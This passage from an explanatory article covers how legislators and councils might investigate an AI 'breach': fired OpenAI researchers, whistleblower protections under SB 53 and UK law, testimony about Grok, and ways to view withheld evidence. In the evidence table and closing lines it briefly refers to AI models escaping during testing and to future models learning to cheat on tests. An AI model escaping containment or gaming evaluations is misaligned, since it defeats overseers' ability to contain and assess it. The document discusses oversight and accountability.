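The October letter was mainly about three researchers whom OpenAI had fired, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report on the breach with two others. The company said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not because of their safety concerns. The researchers said they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The missing messages might have settled the matter.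 Without them, an investigator may have to rely on what the participants remember and on OpenAI's personnel files.

In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies for stronger whistleblower protection, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have good reason to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. SB 53 doesn't protect them if they confide in an outside researcher such as Greenblatt. Other Californian law protects employees who testify to a public body about suspected illegality, but a dangerous test may be legal.

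In Britain, MPs are on the official list of people to whom workers can report certain kinds of wrongdoing and keep their legal protection. An engineer at Google DeepMind could therefore report a concern to an MP, but would be protected only if it involved something the law covers, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety.

Whistleblowers can be wrong, and they usually see only part of a company. At the SpaceXAI hearing, Devin Kim said the company had fired him after he raised concerns about Grok. He also testified that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she didn't know about his dismissal or his allegations, so she neither confirmed nor refuted them.

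The council could check Kim's figure against a staff list for those dates that describes each person's work. It would also need to know whether he counted people who tested Grok's safeguards or only those who trained the model to behave safely. Menin has proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines from AI companies that break the law. The payments may persuade people to risk their careers, but would also give them a financial reason to describe an incident as a violation, so investigators would need to check their claims more carefully.

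### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this evidence. OpenAI's logs may contain stolen passwords and working attacks on software that other organisations still use. Casar asked OpenAI to release the logs publicly, which gave the company a sound reason to refuse. It would have been harder for OpenAI to refuse a request to read them in private.

| Evidence about the breach | Reason to withhold it | A way for a committee to see it |
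|---|---|---|
| Agents' logs | Criminals could copy the attacks | Read them privately, then publish what is safe once the flaws are fixed |
| The test's tasks and scoring | Rivals could copy them, and future models could learn to cheat | Let an outside expert chosen by the committee study them |
| Internal messages | Staff privacy and possible lawsuits | Remove junior employees' names and interview the people who made the decisions |
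| The number of earlier escapes | Mostly embarrassment | Ask for the number in public |

Senate rules allow a committee to close a session to protect certain trade secrets, and British committees can take evidence in private. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a company has little remedy if a senator reads its secrets aloud. A committee can reduce that risk by limiting copies and agreeing in advance who will decide what to publish.

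Closed sessions have the same drawbacks as private briefings, since outside experts can't check the evidence and members can't quote it. A committee could publish a short account afterwards of what it asked for, what it saw and what the company refused to show.

Much of the information that Casar said was missing from OpenAI's reply wouldn't require a closed session. It is hard to see how criminals or competitors could use the number of times models had escaped, or the date OpenAI had classified the models' risk.
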